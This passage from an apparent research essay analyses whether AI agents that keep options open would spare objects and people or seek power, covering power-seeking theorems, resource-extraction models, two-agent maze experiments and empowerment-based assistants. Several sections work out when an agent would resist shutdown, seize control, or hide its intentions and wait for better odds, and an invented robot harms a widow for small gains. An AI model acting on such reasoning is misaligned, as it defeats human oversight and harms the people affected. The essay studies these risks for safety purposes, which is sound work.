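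The choice between sparing and breaking a vase isn't such a fork, because a robot that spares the vase can still reach every end state in which it is broken. If all end states have independent rewards, the vase is broken in the best one half the time. With ten vases, all of them are whole in the best end state only about one time in a thousand. Turner made a similar concession about the game SafeLife. He expected optimal policies to tend not to disturb any given green pattern, but thought that most of these policies would probably destroy at least one.

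### Environments with chance events

The commenter also objected that the theorems rarely apply when chance plays a part. Turner and colleagues had argued that average-optimal agents tend not to die immediately in Pac-Man. But suppose one of the ghosts moves at random. A player who dies now can be certain of a particular final screen, while a player who stays alive can't, because the screen includes the ghosts' positions. The options after surviving therefore contain no exact copy of the option of dying, and the theorem doesn't apply. The commenter asked for an example of an environment that has randomness in every transition and meets the theorems' conditions. The paper leaves irregular randomness to future work, which might cover sets of options that are "almost similar".

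The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the agent may still tend to survive when the conditions don't hold. But chance can remove any tendency to spare the vase. Suppose a cat has a 1 percent chance of knocking the vase over at every step, and the robot can't keep the cat out. Over an unlimited future, the share of time the vase is intact approaches zero, whatever the robot does. If the robot maximises its long-run average reward, it therefore gains nothing by sparing the vase.

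### Whose uncertainty it is

If each of the four end states in the two-room example has an independent reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the best of the four rewards averages 0.80 and the best of two averages 0.67. Sparing the vase is therefore worth 0.13 on average, but two very different situations can produce this average.

In one, the robot itself doesn't know the rewards when it passes the vase, but will learn them before it settles. It expects 0.80 if it spares the vase and 0.67 if it breaks it, so it would take a detour that lowered its expected reward by up to 0.13. This is option value, and it depends on the same conditions as in the wetland example. If the robot were never going to learn the rewards, it would expect 0.50 either way and take the shortcut.

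In the other situation, the robot knows its rewards and we don't. Our averages are still 0.80 and 0.67, but the robot doesn't use them. It compares the best end state in which the vase is whole with the best one in which it is broken. For half of the possible goals, the best end state has a broken vase, so the robot gains nothing from the detour. For the other half, sparing the vase increases the reward by about 0.27 on average, so the average gain over all goals is 0.13.

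If the detour reduces reward by 0.10, robots that don't know their rewards always take it, because 0.13 is more than 0.10. Robots that know their rewards take it only about 38 percent of the time, even though the rewards, the rooms and the vase are the same. If an agent knows its own goal, an observer's uncertainty about that goal gives the agent no reason to be careful.

The power-seeking theorems concern an observer's uncertainty about the agent's reward function. Turner and colleagues describe a distribution over reward functions as "our prior beliefs" about it. For example, people may know where they will deploy a system without knowing its exact reward function. They add that their results also cover the case where we know the reward function, but "most" then refers to most shuffled versions of that function, which an agent maximising its own reward has no reason to consider.

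The theorems therefore predict which action an unknown goal will favour. If an agent knows its goal and that goal doesn't involve the vase, the agent will take the shorter path.

A designer can give an agent a reason to be careful by putting a range of goals into its reward, as attainable utility preservation does with its auxiliary rewards. Turner discussed this method and his work on power in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021). Both average over many goals, but only attainable utility preservation changes what the agent does, because its average is part of a penalty in the agent's reward. The average in POWER changes only what we expect the agent to do.

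### Which goals are plausible

How much the agent's uncertainty about its goals protects the vase depends on which goals it thinks it might have. Assuming an independent reward for every state makes calculation easier but is implausible for real systems. Turner later wrote that giving each state its own reward is practically impossible in an environment with a trillion states. Independent rewards also protect the vase less as the model becomes more detailed. With two rooms and ten vases there are 2,048 end states, and breaking one vase leaves 1,024. This lowers the expected best reward by only about 0.0005, so even an agent completely uncertain about its rewards would give up almost nothing to save the vase.

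People usually base rewards on a few features of the environment, such as points scored or dots eaten. If the reward in our example depends only on the room, there are two independent rewards, one for each room. The expected best reward is then 0.67 whether or not the vase is whole, so the robot does better by taking any shortcut that breaks the vase. This holds even if the robot doesn't yet know which room will have the higher reward, because it is uncertain only about the rooms.

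In one of Turner's examples, an agent in the video game *Minecraft* receives a reward equal to a weighted sum of the iron and coal in chests near its starting point after two days of game time. If either weight is positive and the training is good enough, Turner expects the agent to stay alive, because a dead agent can't collect anything. But the agent has no use for a flower bed beside the chests. Staying alive helps with nearly every goal that requires the agent to do something, whereas a particular flower bed or vase helps only with goals that involve it. Evidence that agents tend to avoid shutdown is therefore weak evidence that they will spare a vase.

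Basing rewards on features doesn't always weaken the tendency to keep options open. In another of Turner's examples, the agent can go left to a place marked with a triangle, or right, where it can choose between a circle and a star. If its reward depends only on the shape, and the three shapes have different rewards, going right is best under two thirds of the ways to assign them. The tendency depends on whether the options that an action keeps open differ in some feature that affects the reward. If the features don't include the vase's condition, keeping the vase whole adds no such difference.

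The agent may think its goal could involve the vase. Suppose that with probability *q* the four end states have independent rewards, and otherwise only the room matters. If the agent will learn its goal before settling in an end state, it gains 0.13*q* by sparing the vase. If *q* is 1 percent, it will give up at most 0.0013 to take a detour around the vase.

A preference for simple goals is unlikely to make *q* large. Some researchers model beliefs about goals with a simplicity prior, which halves a reward function's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. Turner showed that such a prior can't make option-keeping goals negligible, because a short piece of extra code can turn any goal that favours fewer options into one that favours more by swapping its rewards. But if that code takes 15 bits, his argument guarantees only that option-keeping goals have at least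 about 1/33,000 of the probability of the others. He thinks the true figure is much higher.

This result does little to protect the vase. "Be in room A" takes less code than "be in room A with the vase whole". If mentioning the vase adds ten bits, the second goal gets about a thousandth of the probability of the first. Turner remarked that the simplest reward function is probably one that gives every state the same reward, and that other very simple ones probably also make both kinds of action optimal. If avoiding the vase takes a small detour, these ties become reasons to break it.

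The tendency can also disappear when goals depend on much more detail. A commenter imagined a room with a security camera whose recording is part of the state. The robot can then never return to an earlier state, and every sequence of actions produces a different recording. If the robot always has the same number of actions available, it has as many possible recordings ahead of it after breaking the vase as it would if the vase were intact. With an independent reward for each state, its POWER is the same in both cases. Turner agreed that most goals over such detailed states would favour no particular kind of action. He expected the tendency to return for realistic goals, which mostly don't depend on the recording. That seems reasonable, but it means that we can't just count states to find out whether breaking the vase removes valuable options. We first need to know which differences between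 states the goals depend on.

The commenter's swap has a similar weakness, because it pairs every goal that calls for a whole vase with one that calls for a broken vase without showing that both are equally likely. People ask for whole vases much more often than for broken ones. An assistant that gets its tasks from people may therefore have a better reason to spare the vase than either side's count implies.

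Suppose that 2 percent of people's requests need the vase whole and 0.1 percent need it broken. If the assistant knows its present task and earns reward for nothing else, it will take a shortcut through the vase in 98 percent of cases. If it also gives full weight to one later request that it can't yet predict, keeping the vase whole is worth at least 2 percent of the reward for a task. It will then take a detour if doing so reduces its reward by less than that.

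## How keeping options open can lead to taking control

An assistant that gives weight to requests it cannot yet predict will take a short detour to avoid breaking a vase. For the same reason, it may take a neighbour's ladder or hide the vase from its owner. Suppose again that 2 percent of later requests need the vase, and that another 5 percent need a ladder, which the assistant does not have. Taking the neighbour's ladder is then worth up to 5 percent of the reward for a task, more than the assistant would give up to spare the vase. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the owner will give the vase away before anyone asks for it, hiding it is worth 0.2 percent of that reward.

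"Preservation" can refer to three different motives, and only the first is restraint. An agent *conserves* options when it avoids destroying ones it has, *acquires* options when it gains ones it lacked, and *guards* options when it stops others from closing them.

Option value gives an agent reason to conserve the options it has, acquire new ones, and guard them against others. Suppose an agent can do A, and will know whether B is better before it chooses. The expected gain from also having B available is the most it would give up either to keep B or to get it. Guarding B is worth that gain multiplied by the chance that somebody else would otherwise remove it. An agent that values options only for their usefulness therefore can't value conserving them without also valuing acquiring and guarding them.

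People usually see a large difference between keeping what they have and taking what they don't have, mainly because they care who owns what. An agent's calculation of its options doesn't include ownership unless a designer adds it. The baseline that stopped agents from taking sushi off a belt was one such addition, and attainable utility preservation's penalty on gains was another.

Guarding options becomes most dangerous when it concerns people's control over the agent, because switching an agent off closes nearly all its options at once. Gallow found that agents with random desires are biased towards having more choices later, but not towards surviving. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts this and argues more simply that human override sets an agent back because, if a goal takes time, stopping the agent early makes it less likely to succeed. That seems right, but the agent still has to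 weigh this setback against the drawbacks of resisting.

### A region the agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model to test whether an agent would leave people alone if it had no interest in them and could find plenty of resources elsewhere.

In the model, the world consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores only the final state of the world, by adding up a value for each region. It is indifferent to a region if that region's value is the same whatever happens there.

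Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from a region the agent is indifferent to if

- the agent can extract them using only resources that its plans elsewhere leave idle,
- no step of the extraction leaves it with fewer resources than before, and
- the new resources allow it to do better elsewhere than it ever could without them.

The proof compares leaving the region alone with extracting its resources and spending them elsewhere. The agent is indifferent to the region, so both strategies get the same value there, and the better one is whichever gets more value elsewhere. The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region, and how much depends on how much it can use.

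A weaker theorem drops the last condition. If the resources are available but don't improve the agent's score, at least one optimal strategy still extracts them. The agent's indifference to the region therefore doesn't protect it, because the agent has no reason to prefer leaving it alone.

The agent in this model knows its goal and everything about the world, so it doesn't value flexibility for its own sake. It acquires resources because it has a use for them. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need has another reason to acquire them, since energy and materials are useful for many tasks.

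### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means burned out. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in a region, which permanently turns the bit into X and gives the agent one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

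As an invented example, suppose that people live in a region that reads 1010 and want it to stay that way, but the agent gives this region a weight of zero. The only other region reads 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two bits in the other region to change the remaining two to 1s, so it scores 2. If it burns all four bits in the people's region, it has enough energy to change every 0 in the other region to a 1, so it scores 4.

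More generally, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as one region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the region the agent is indifferent to. Each burning is an irreversible change, so the agent loses the option of restoring 1010, but it has no use for that pattern.

An agent that doesn't know how much energy it will need, or whether it will come to value the pattern, has a reason to leave the bits unburned for now, because they can still provide energy later. But if the people are going to burn two of the four bits for their own purposes, an agent that waits will get only two units of energy from their region and will score 3 instead of 4. To prevent this, it would give up as much as 1 point of its score to fence the people out, or it could burn all four bits immediately. The agent's reason to conserve the bits is therefore also a reason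 to keep them away from the people who live there.

Giving the agent some concern for the people's region doesn't necessarily help. If each 1 there has even a small positive weight, every optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in the region. The agent burns the remaining bits or sets them to 1, depending on the weights, so people who wanted 1010 may get XXXX or 1111.

### When the agent leaves the region alone

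The theorem doesn't apply if the region contains nothing worth taking. For example, if the other region already reads 1111, more energy can't raise the agent's score, so the agent has no reason either to burn the people's bits or to spare them.

The theorem also fails if taking the resources uses up more than they yield. If the people defend their region so well that burning a bit uses as much energy as it releases, the agent scores 2 whether or not it takes the resources. If burning a bit uses any more energy than that, leaving the region alone is strictly better.

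Finally, the agent may care enough about the region to give up the gain. Stripping the region raises the agent's score elsewhere from 2 to 4. If the agent values the pattern 1010 at more than this gain of 2, and any change to the pattern loses that value, it leaves the pattern alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general version, in which the gain elsewhere has to exceed the most the agent could care about the region's state.

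They doubt that the first two exceptions would protect the Earth from a superintelligent machine. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy on average. They argue that the far greater energy in space wouldn't protect the Earth, because the agent could take both.

This last argument depends partly on how the model treats time. The agent acts in every region at once and scores only the final state, so stripping one region never delays its work in another. A real agent may have to choose between regions, and if it is in a hurry, like Gallow's milk deliverer, it would lose time by collecting energy it doesn't need. The model is more plausible for an agent with a very large goal and many years to pursue it.

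The model also allows for trade, and an agent deals with people peacefully as long as trading gives it more resources than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore expect cooperation from machines that are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not from a machine that nobody could stop from rearranging the human region. They acknowledge that the model represents other agents only crudely, as part of an environment whose reactions the agent can predict. The losses from fighting people are therefore an input to the model, and the theorem can't be used to estimate them.

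### Two agents in a maze

Experiments with POWER put a second agent into the world. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, the last of three posts published on the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, extended Turner and colleagues' measure to a simulated human and a simulated AI. They calculated it as follows:

1. Draw a reward function for the human and another for the AI.
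2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random, and then freeze that policy.
3. Find the AI's best policy against the frozen human.
4. Repeat for many pairs of reward functions, and average what each agent can expect to earn from a given state.

The human's average, normalised as before, is the human's POWER in that state, and likewise for the AI. Freezing the human represents an AI that learns much faster than people do. It also means the human never adapts to the AI.

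The agents moved around a maze with 31 open cells. Each state consisted of both agents' positions, so there were 961 states when the agents could share a cell and 930 when they could not. Every state gave each agent an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Harris and Suo measured the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's POWER across all states. A negative correlation means that states with better prospects for the AI tend to have worse prospects for the human.

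| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations were negative, although the two agents' rewards were unrelated. For example, when γ was 0.1 and the agents could share a cell, the human's POWER in one position fell from 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor to 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where the AI had more moves. In an earlier experiment on a 3 × 3 grid, the correlation was about −0.5 and rose to zero only when the agents' rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

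Forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they were next to each other and in the way, so both had an interest in keeping apart. When the agents were far-sighted (γ = 0.99), the AI had the most POWER when it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, gaining options by taking away the human's. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

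Harris and Suo conclude that agents with independent final goals tend to compete for useful states. But "independent" here means only that the rewards are statistically unrelated. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, and Harris and Suo mention in a footnote that whenever the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards. The goals therefore conflict in the ordinary sense, since the two agents usually want the maze in different states.

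Suppose instead that each agent's reward depended only on its own position. If the agents could share cells, neither could help or hinder the other, and the correlation across the 961 states would be zero. If they couldn't, they would still conflict whenever both wanted the same cell. The experiments are therefore good evidence that agents with unrelated preferences about the same things will compete, but weaker evidence about an AI that is indifferent to people. Such an AI competes with people only if they have something it can use or are in its way.

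The correlations also don't measure how often an AI would trap a human. POWER is an average over goals, and none of the simulated agents tries to maximise it. Harris and Suo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, and suggest testing rewards that are rarer and more uneven, as real-world rewards often are.

### Whether the risk of failure would hold an agent back

An AI agent's attempt to seize control is itself hard to undo. If the attempt fails, people may switch the agent off, and even if they don't, they will probably never trust it again. An agent that values its options therefore has a reason not to try.

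This reply is right that an agent can lose options by trying to take control, but the loss comes almost entirely from failure. An agent that succeeds can usually still do what it could do before, and it may even be able to hand control back, although people may be unable to reverse the change themselves. So the strength of the reply depends on how likely the agent is to fail and what it can expect if it doesn't try.

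Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model of this choice. An agent earns 1 at every step while it is running. If it stays under human control, people shut it down with probability *p* at each step, and it earns nothing afterwards. It can instead spend one step taking control, at a cost of C, after which nobody can shut it down. Taking control is better if

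γ/(1 − γ) − C > 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

At γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, staying under control is worth 50.25 and taking control is worth 99 − C. The agent should take control if C is less than 48.75, or almost 49 steps' worth of reward. At γ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, the limit is only about 3.7.

Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, which leaves out the main reason not to try. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and that people shut the agent down for good if it fails. If the attempt has no other downside, the agent should try only if *s* × 99 is more than the value of staying under control. At γ = 0.99, this gives the following thresholds.

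| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of staying under control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | not worthwhile even if certain |

The reply works well for an agent that people will probably leave running. If the risk of shutdown is 0.1 percent per step, an agent with a 90 percent chance of taking control should still not try. But an agent that expects people to shut it down soon loses little by trying, and if the risk is 10 percent, it should try even if it will probably fail. Frequent threats of shutdown can thus make an attempt more attractive. Saklakov describes a similar problem for people, who have a reason to shut an agent down first if they believe it would gain by taking control.

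These figures apply only to an agent that does better the longer it runs. Saklakov cites Turner and colleagues' theorems for the claim that almost every reward function makes an agent avoid shutdown, but the theorems prove less. Many reward functions in the eight-state graph favoured being off. An agent with a short task may also have no use for control. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an agent with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would help.

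### Waiting for better odds

An agent that holds back now may still plan to take control later. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step currently has a 60 percent chance of succeeding if it tries to take control. Trying now is worth 0.6 × 99 = 59.4, which beats the 50.25 it would get by never trying. But if its chance will rise to 95 percent in ten steps because it is becoming more capable, waiting and then trying is worth about 86, even allowing for the risk that people shut it down in the meantime.

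The agent should therefore wait, for the same reason the wetland agent waited before clearing the land. Its caution protects people for ten steps, during which it may be hard to distinguish from an agent that intends to cooperate indefinitely, since both avoid alarming their overseers. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect a superintelligent machine to hide its activities in this way until people can no longer stop it.

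They also describe why a machine might not wait. People could build a rival superintelligence, which might take a share of the resources or destroy the first one. This deadline, which the first machine doesn't control, might force it to act prematurely. In the example, suppose that a rival may take over at the end of the ten steps and leave the agent with nothing. The agent should try now, with its 60 percent chance, if it thinks the probability of a rival takeover is more than about 35 percent. An agent that wants to keep its options open can then find waiting riskier than an attempt that may well fail.

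An agent that is uncertain about its own objective has another reason to hold back, as in the off-switch game, because it may need people to tell it what they want. But it could take control and still ask them, provided they survive and feel free to answer honestly. Its need for information is therefore a reason to keep people available as advisers. That need is a reason to leave them in charge only if the agent can't get equally good advice without doing so, or if its objective might include people being in charge.

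### When success is almost certain

Carlsmith separates the considerations that decide whether an agent "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways people did not intend. The agent compares its best rogue plan with its best alternative, weighing how likely the rogue plan is to succeed, how much it values the resulting power, how bad failure would be, and how much it dislikes what the plan would require it to do. In his example, an employee could steal $10 million from her company with a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. She may refuse because she likes her job, fears prison, doesn't want to live on the run, or thinks stealing is wrong.

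Many of these obstacles disappear for an agent that could take over the world easily and in many ways. It hardly needs to consider failure, and if it objects to one method, it can probably find another that it doesn't mind. It then needs only to value being in control slightly more than its best alternative, much as in Tarsney's case of near-absolute power.

The reply from irreversibility is therefore most useful for agents capable enough to consider taking control but not to be confident of success. People can strengthen it by making attempts to take control likely to fail and by making continued cooperation worthwhile for the agent. They also have to keep the odds of success from improving as the agent becomes more capable, because otherwise it may wait. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent agent could gain an overwhelming advantage, especially if AI capabilities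 advance quickly, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent this.

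## Harm to people that leaves the agent's options intact

An agent can do serious harm without taking control of anything. Many of the worst things it could do to a person would not remove any option the agent would ever use, so wanting to keep its options open gives it almost no reason to avoid them.

Suppose the robot now looks after an elderly widow's house, and it can finish its tasks sooner by destroying or removing things she cares about. Each time, its expected loss on later tasks is

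q × min(v − r, c).

Here q is the chance that a later task will need the thing, and v is what that task is worth. If the thing is gone, the robot can either use the best substitute and earn r, or restore it, which lowers its payoff by c. The robot goes ahead if the time it saves is worth more than its expected loss, which doesn't include the widow's loss.

In the invented figures below, each later task is worth 1 and each shortcut is worth 0.05.

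| What the robot does | Chance that a later task needs what is gone | Loss on that task | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns her late husband's letters to clear a shelf | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Brings home a similar dog instead of searching for her lost one | 90% | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Photographs her diaries and throws them away | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Takes away her wheelchair ramp, which is in its way | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
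| Locks her in a cupboard for an hour while it works | – | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes all five shortcuts.

The robot burns the widow's letters because it has almost no use for them. It would keep them if it saw more than a 5 percent chance of needing them for a task. But the widow's requests are a poor guide to what matters to her, since she may reread the letters every Sunday and never ask the robot to fetch them.

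The new dog needs the same walks and eats the same food, so the robot can do nearly all its dog-related tasks as well as before. People may be replaceable in the same way to an agent that depends on them. If it needs somebody to sign for parcels, it loses no option when one neighbour dies, as long as another can sign.

Photographs of the diaries preserve everything the robot might need to look up in them. If an agent's possible tasks require only information, it can let a species die out without losing options, as long as it keeps the species' genome. Likewise, it has no further use for a person once it has written down what they know.

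A robot that removes the ramp a widow needs to leave her house can put it back in an hour, but she can't rebuild it herself, so the change is irreversible only for her. If the robot would restore the ramp when she told it to, she would have the same options as the robot. Otherwise, she could be stuck indoors for years even though the robot still has the parts to rebuild the ramp.

Suppose a robot shuts a widow in a dark cupboard for an hour and then lets her out. Everything in the house is as it was, and no later task has become harder. If we include her memory in the state, the earlier state can't be recovered. But every pleasant conversation also changes her memory permanently, so counting lost states can't distinguish a conversation from an hour in a dark cupboard.

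### Swapping one thing for another

Some measures of options stay the same when one option replaces another, even if the agent cares only about its options. Empowerment, for example, measures how much an agent's actions can determine its future state. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. An agent that can reach eight states has three bits of empowerment, whichever eight they are.

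An agent that maximised its own empowerment would tend to avoid irreversible side effects, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it would also have an incentive to interfere with other people's activities. A designer might therefore penalise only a drop in empowerment compared with a baseline, but they point out that this would miss some damage. If the agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, so it would not be penalised for breaking the vase.

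Relative reachability and the future-task reward with a baseline avoid this problem, because a newly reachable state doesn't make up for a lost one. But both still measure what the agent can reach, so neither would penalise the robot much for taking away the ramp.

### People as a source of novelty

Some proponents of option preservation expect an uncertain AI to preserve people because people produce many discoveries and works of art, and nobody can predict which of these will turn out to be useful.

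The argument is somewhat persuasive. An agent that doesn't know what it will need should value people as a source of things it couldn't have thought of, for the same reason the wetland agent valued a survey. It also has some reason to leave people free, since people who only follow orders probably surprise it less often.

How many people the agent would keep depends on how the value of ideas is distributed. Suppose each person will produce one idea, whose value is independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent will use only the best idea. Extra ideas then soon add very little, just as extra options added little to POWER. The best idea from a thousand people is worth 0.999 on average, and keeping the other eight billion people adds less than 0.001.

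The argument works better if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. If the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*², the value of the best idea grows roughly with the square root of the number of people. The best idea from eight billion people is then worth almost 3,000 times as much as the best from a thousand. Science seems closer to this case, so the agent might have a good reason to keep a large population for a while.

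An agent that keeps people only for the novelty they provide would do so only until it found a more efficient source. If it can design new minds or run many copies of itself with different training, it might get more surprises from the same energy. It would still have a reason to keep people if their ideas differed from anything it could generate, but it could find out whether they did.

Even proponents accept that this protection is conditional. It would lapse if people began to close off possibilities faster than they created them, and an AI might conclude that this was happening as soon as people tried to shut it down. Because it protects people only for the new ideas they produce, it gives the agent little reason to protect someone with advanced dementia, who contributes few, or a past inventor, whose ideas the agent can keep on file. It also doesn't guarantee that the people who remain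 will live well, because hardship and war produce novelty too.

### Whether an indifferent AI would spare people anyway

People who study this question disagree about whether an AI with little interest in humans would kill them all. The argument that people would survive starts from how little the AI might lose by sparing them. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI able to collect all that light would give up just that fraction by leaving the Earth's share alone. Even a very weak reason to keep people alive could outweigh so small a loss.

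The agent might have such a reason if it expected to meet other civilisations that evolved as humans did, and wanted to study people to predict how those civilisations would behave. It might also have one if another AI or a distant civilisation cared about humans and offered something in return for their survival, or if the agent thought such an offer likely enough to justify giving up half a billionth of its energy.

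The objection is that an agent still needs a reason to spare the Earth, even if doing so means giving up little, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model showed. The loss may also be much larger at first, when the agent has only one planet. If it is racing a rival, leaving farmland and cities alone might slow it down when speed matters most. Without a rival, a delay of a few years would be a small loss compared with the billions of years in which it could use the Sun.

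The argument that an agent would spare people for the information they provide seems weak, because records may be enough. An agent that wants to know how people behave could scan some brains, keep a small population to study, and have no need for everyone else. A buyer who wanted only information about humans would accept the same records.

Trade could protect people better, since a buyer could insist that they be alive and well. But a buyer might pay for only a few thousand survivors, or accept people whom the agent recreates later. The agent would also have to believe that such a buyer exists and would find out whether the agent had kept to the deal. If all this worked, the buyer's concern for people would save them. The agent's wish to keep its options open would matter only because it didn't yet know whether a buyer would appear.

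Human survival is also a low standard, because an agent could meet it by keeping ten thousand people alive for any of these reasons and killing everyone else.

### Rewarding an agent for what other people can get

Designers could instead reward the agent for other people's prospects. In one such design, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, multiply the agent's ordinary reward by a "caring coefficient" α₁, and when the agent finishes its task in state *s′*, they add

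γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

V(s′) is the reward somebody could expect to earn later, starting from *s′*. The designer lists several such value functions, which may belong to different people or represent different guesses about one person, and P(V) is the probability of each. The second coefficient, α₂, sets how much weight the agent gives to other people's expected rewards, and at α₂ = 0 it ignores them.

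This reward differs from the future-task reward because each value function can reflect what a particular person can do. The widow's prospects fall when the robot removes the ramp, even though the robot could put it back. If her expected value is 1 with the ramp and 0.5 without it, and α₁ is 1, the robot leaves the ramp in place when α₂ is above about 0.1.

The robot would still lock the widow in the cupboard, as long as it let her out before finishing its task. V(s′) covers only what happens after the task is over, so an hour of misery during it doesn't count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version for agents that act at the same time, in which the agent receives a share of other people's rewards at every step. That version would count the hour in the cupboard if the widow's reward function assigned it a low reward.

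They tested this simultaneous version in a grid modelled on the game *Minecraft*. Two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, make a box in a factory, and leave. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. The second agent follows a fixed policy, and the first learns with α₁ = 1 and different values of α₂.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
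|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and the second agent gains 90, so the first agent returns it when α₂ is above 1/90. A small amount of concern therefore prevents most of the harm. When one agent lets the other go first, it loses 8 and the other gains 8, so the total stays the same.

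Concern for one person can also restrict another. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point for every step it takes. The second agent owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points when someone walks through it. If the first agent ignores the owner's losses, it crosses the garden. If it weighs them equally with its own, it walks around. If it gives them ten times that weight, it loses 50 points to build a fence, and the third agent has to take the longer route as well.

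A designer can also cap V(s′) at its value in the initial state, so that the agent loses reward for making someone's prospects worse but gains none for making them better. In another example, several agents share a doll. An agent with the original reward moves the doll closer to most of the others, but one with the capped reward leaves it in place, because moving it would make it harder for one agent to reach. The capped reward still lets an agent offset a harm with a benefit. It could break the widow's window and mend her roof, if she ended up no worse off overall.

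An agent given this reward may avoid finishing its task if it expects a large penalty for the state it leaves behind, and different people's rewards may be on different scales. A more basic difficulty is obtaining the value functions, which can protect the letters only if someone has represented how much the widow cares about them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't try to solve this problem, though they suggest that designers might learn a realistic distribution of value functions by observing an environment, or through simulation or crowdsourcing. With accurate value functions, the reward would protect people's welfare, but designers could no longer avoid having to find out what people value.

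### Helping someone without knowing her goal

Researchers have tried to avoid that problem by rewarding an assistant for a person's empowerment. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds the person's estimated empowerment, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses, to the assistant's ordinary reward. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. In the paper's illustration, a robot controls four doors in front of a person. One is too small for her and two lead to the same place, so the robot opens only one of those two and the fourth door.

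They compared this method with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the person's goal from her movements. The test placed a simulated person in a small grid, trapped by heavy blocks that the assistant could move. The results below are from 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on each side.

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
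| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the person's real goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about where she wanted to go. The empowerment assistant did not infer a goal, so it couldn't guess wrong, but the person took longer to arrive.

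Empowerment takes so much computation to calculate that Du and colleagues used a rough substitute when they tested the method on people. The substitute estimated how controllable a simulated spacecraft was by running ten random trajectories and measuring how widely their end points varied. Twenty volunteers played *Lunar Lander*, steering the spacecraft to a landing site with help from a computer copilot that couldn't see the site. On average, they landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent of the time with one that was also rewarded for controllability. They also rated their own control of the lander higher with the second copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference wasn't significant after a correction for the number of questions.

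The copilot helped only because the researchers gave empowerment a low weight. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because the lander can reach many landing sites only while it is still in the air. With a high enough weight, the copilot would never let the player land. People usually want options so that they can choose among them, and choosing often means giving up the rest.

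### One person's options against another's

The people in these tests had the assistant to themselves. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not instructed to help. The assistant, user and bystander shared a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random.

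| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's inferred goal. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's prospects by assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop the bystander from moving. It wasn't acting for the bystander's sake, and in some other layouts it pushed a box towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

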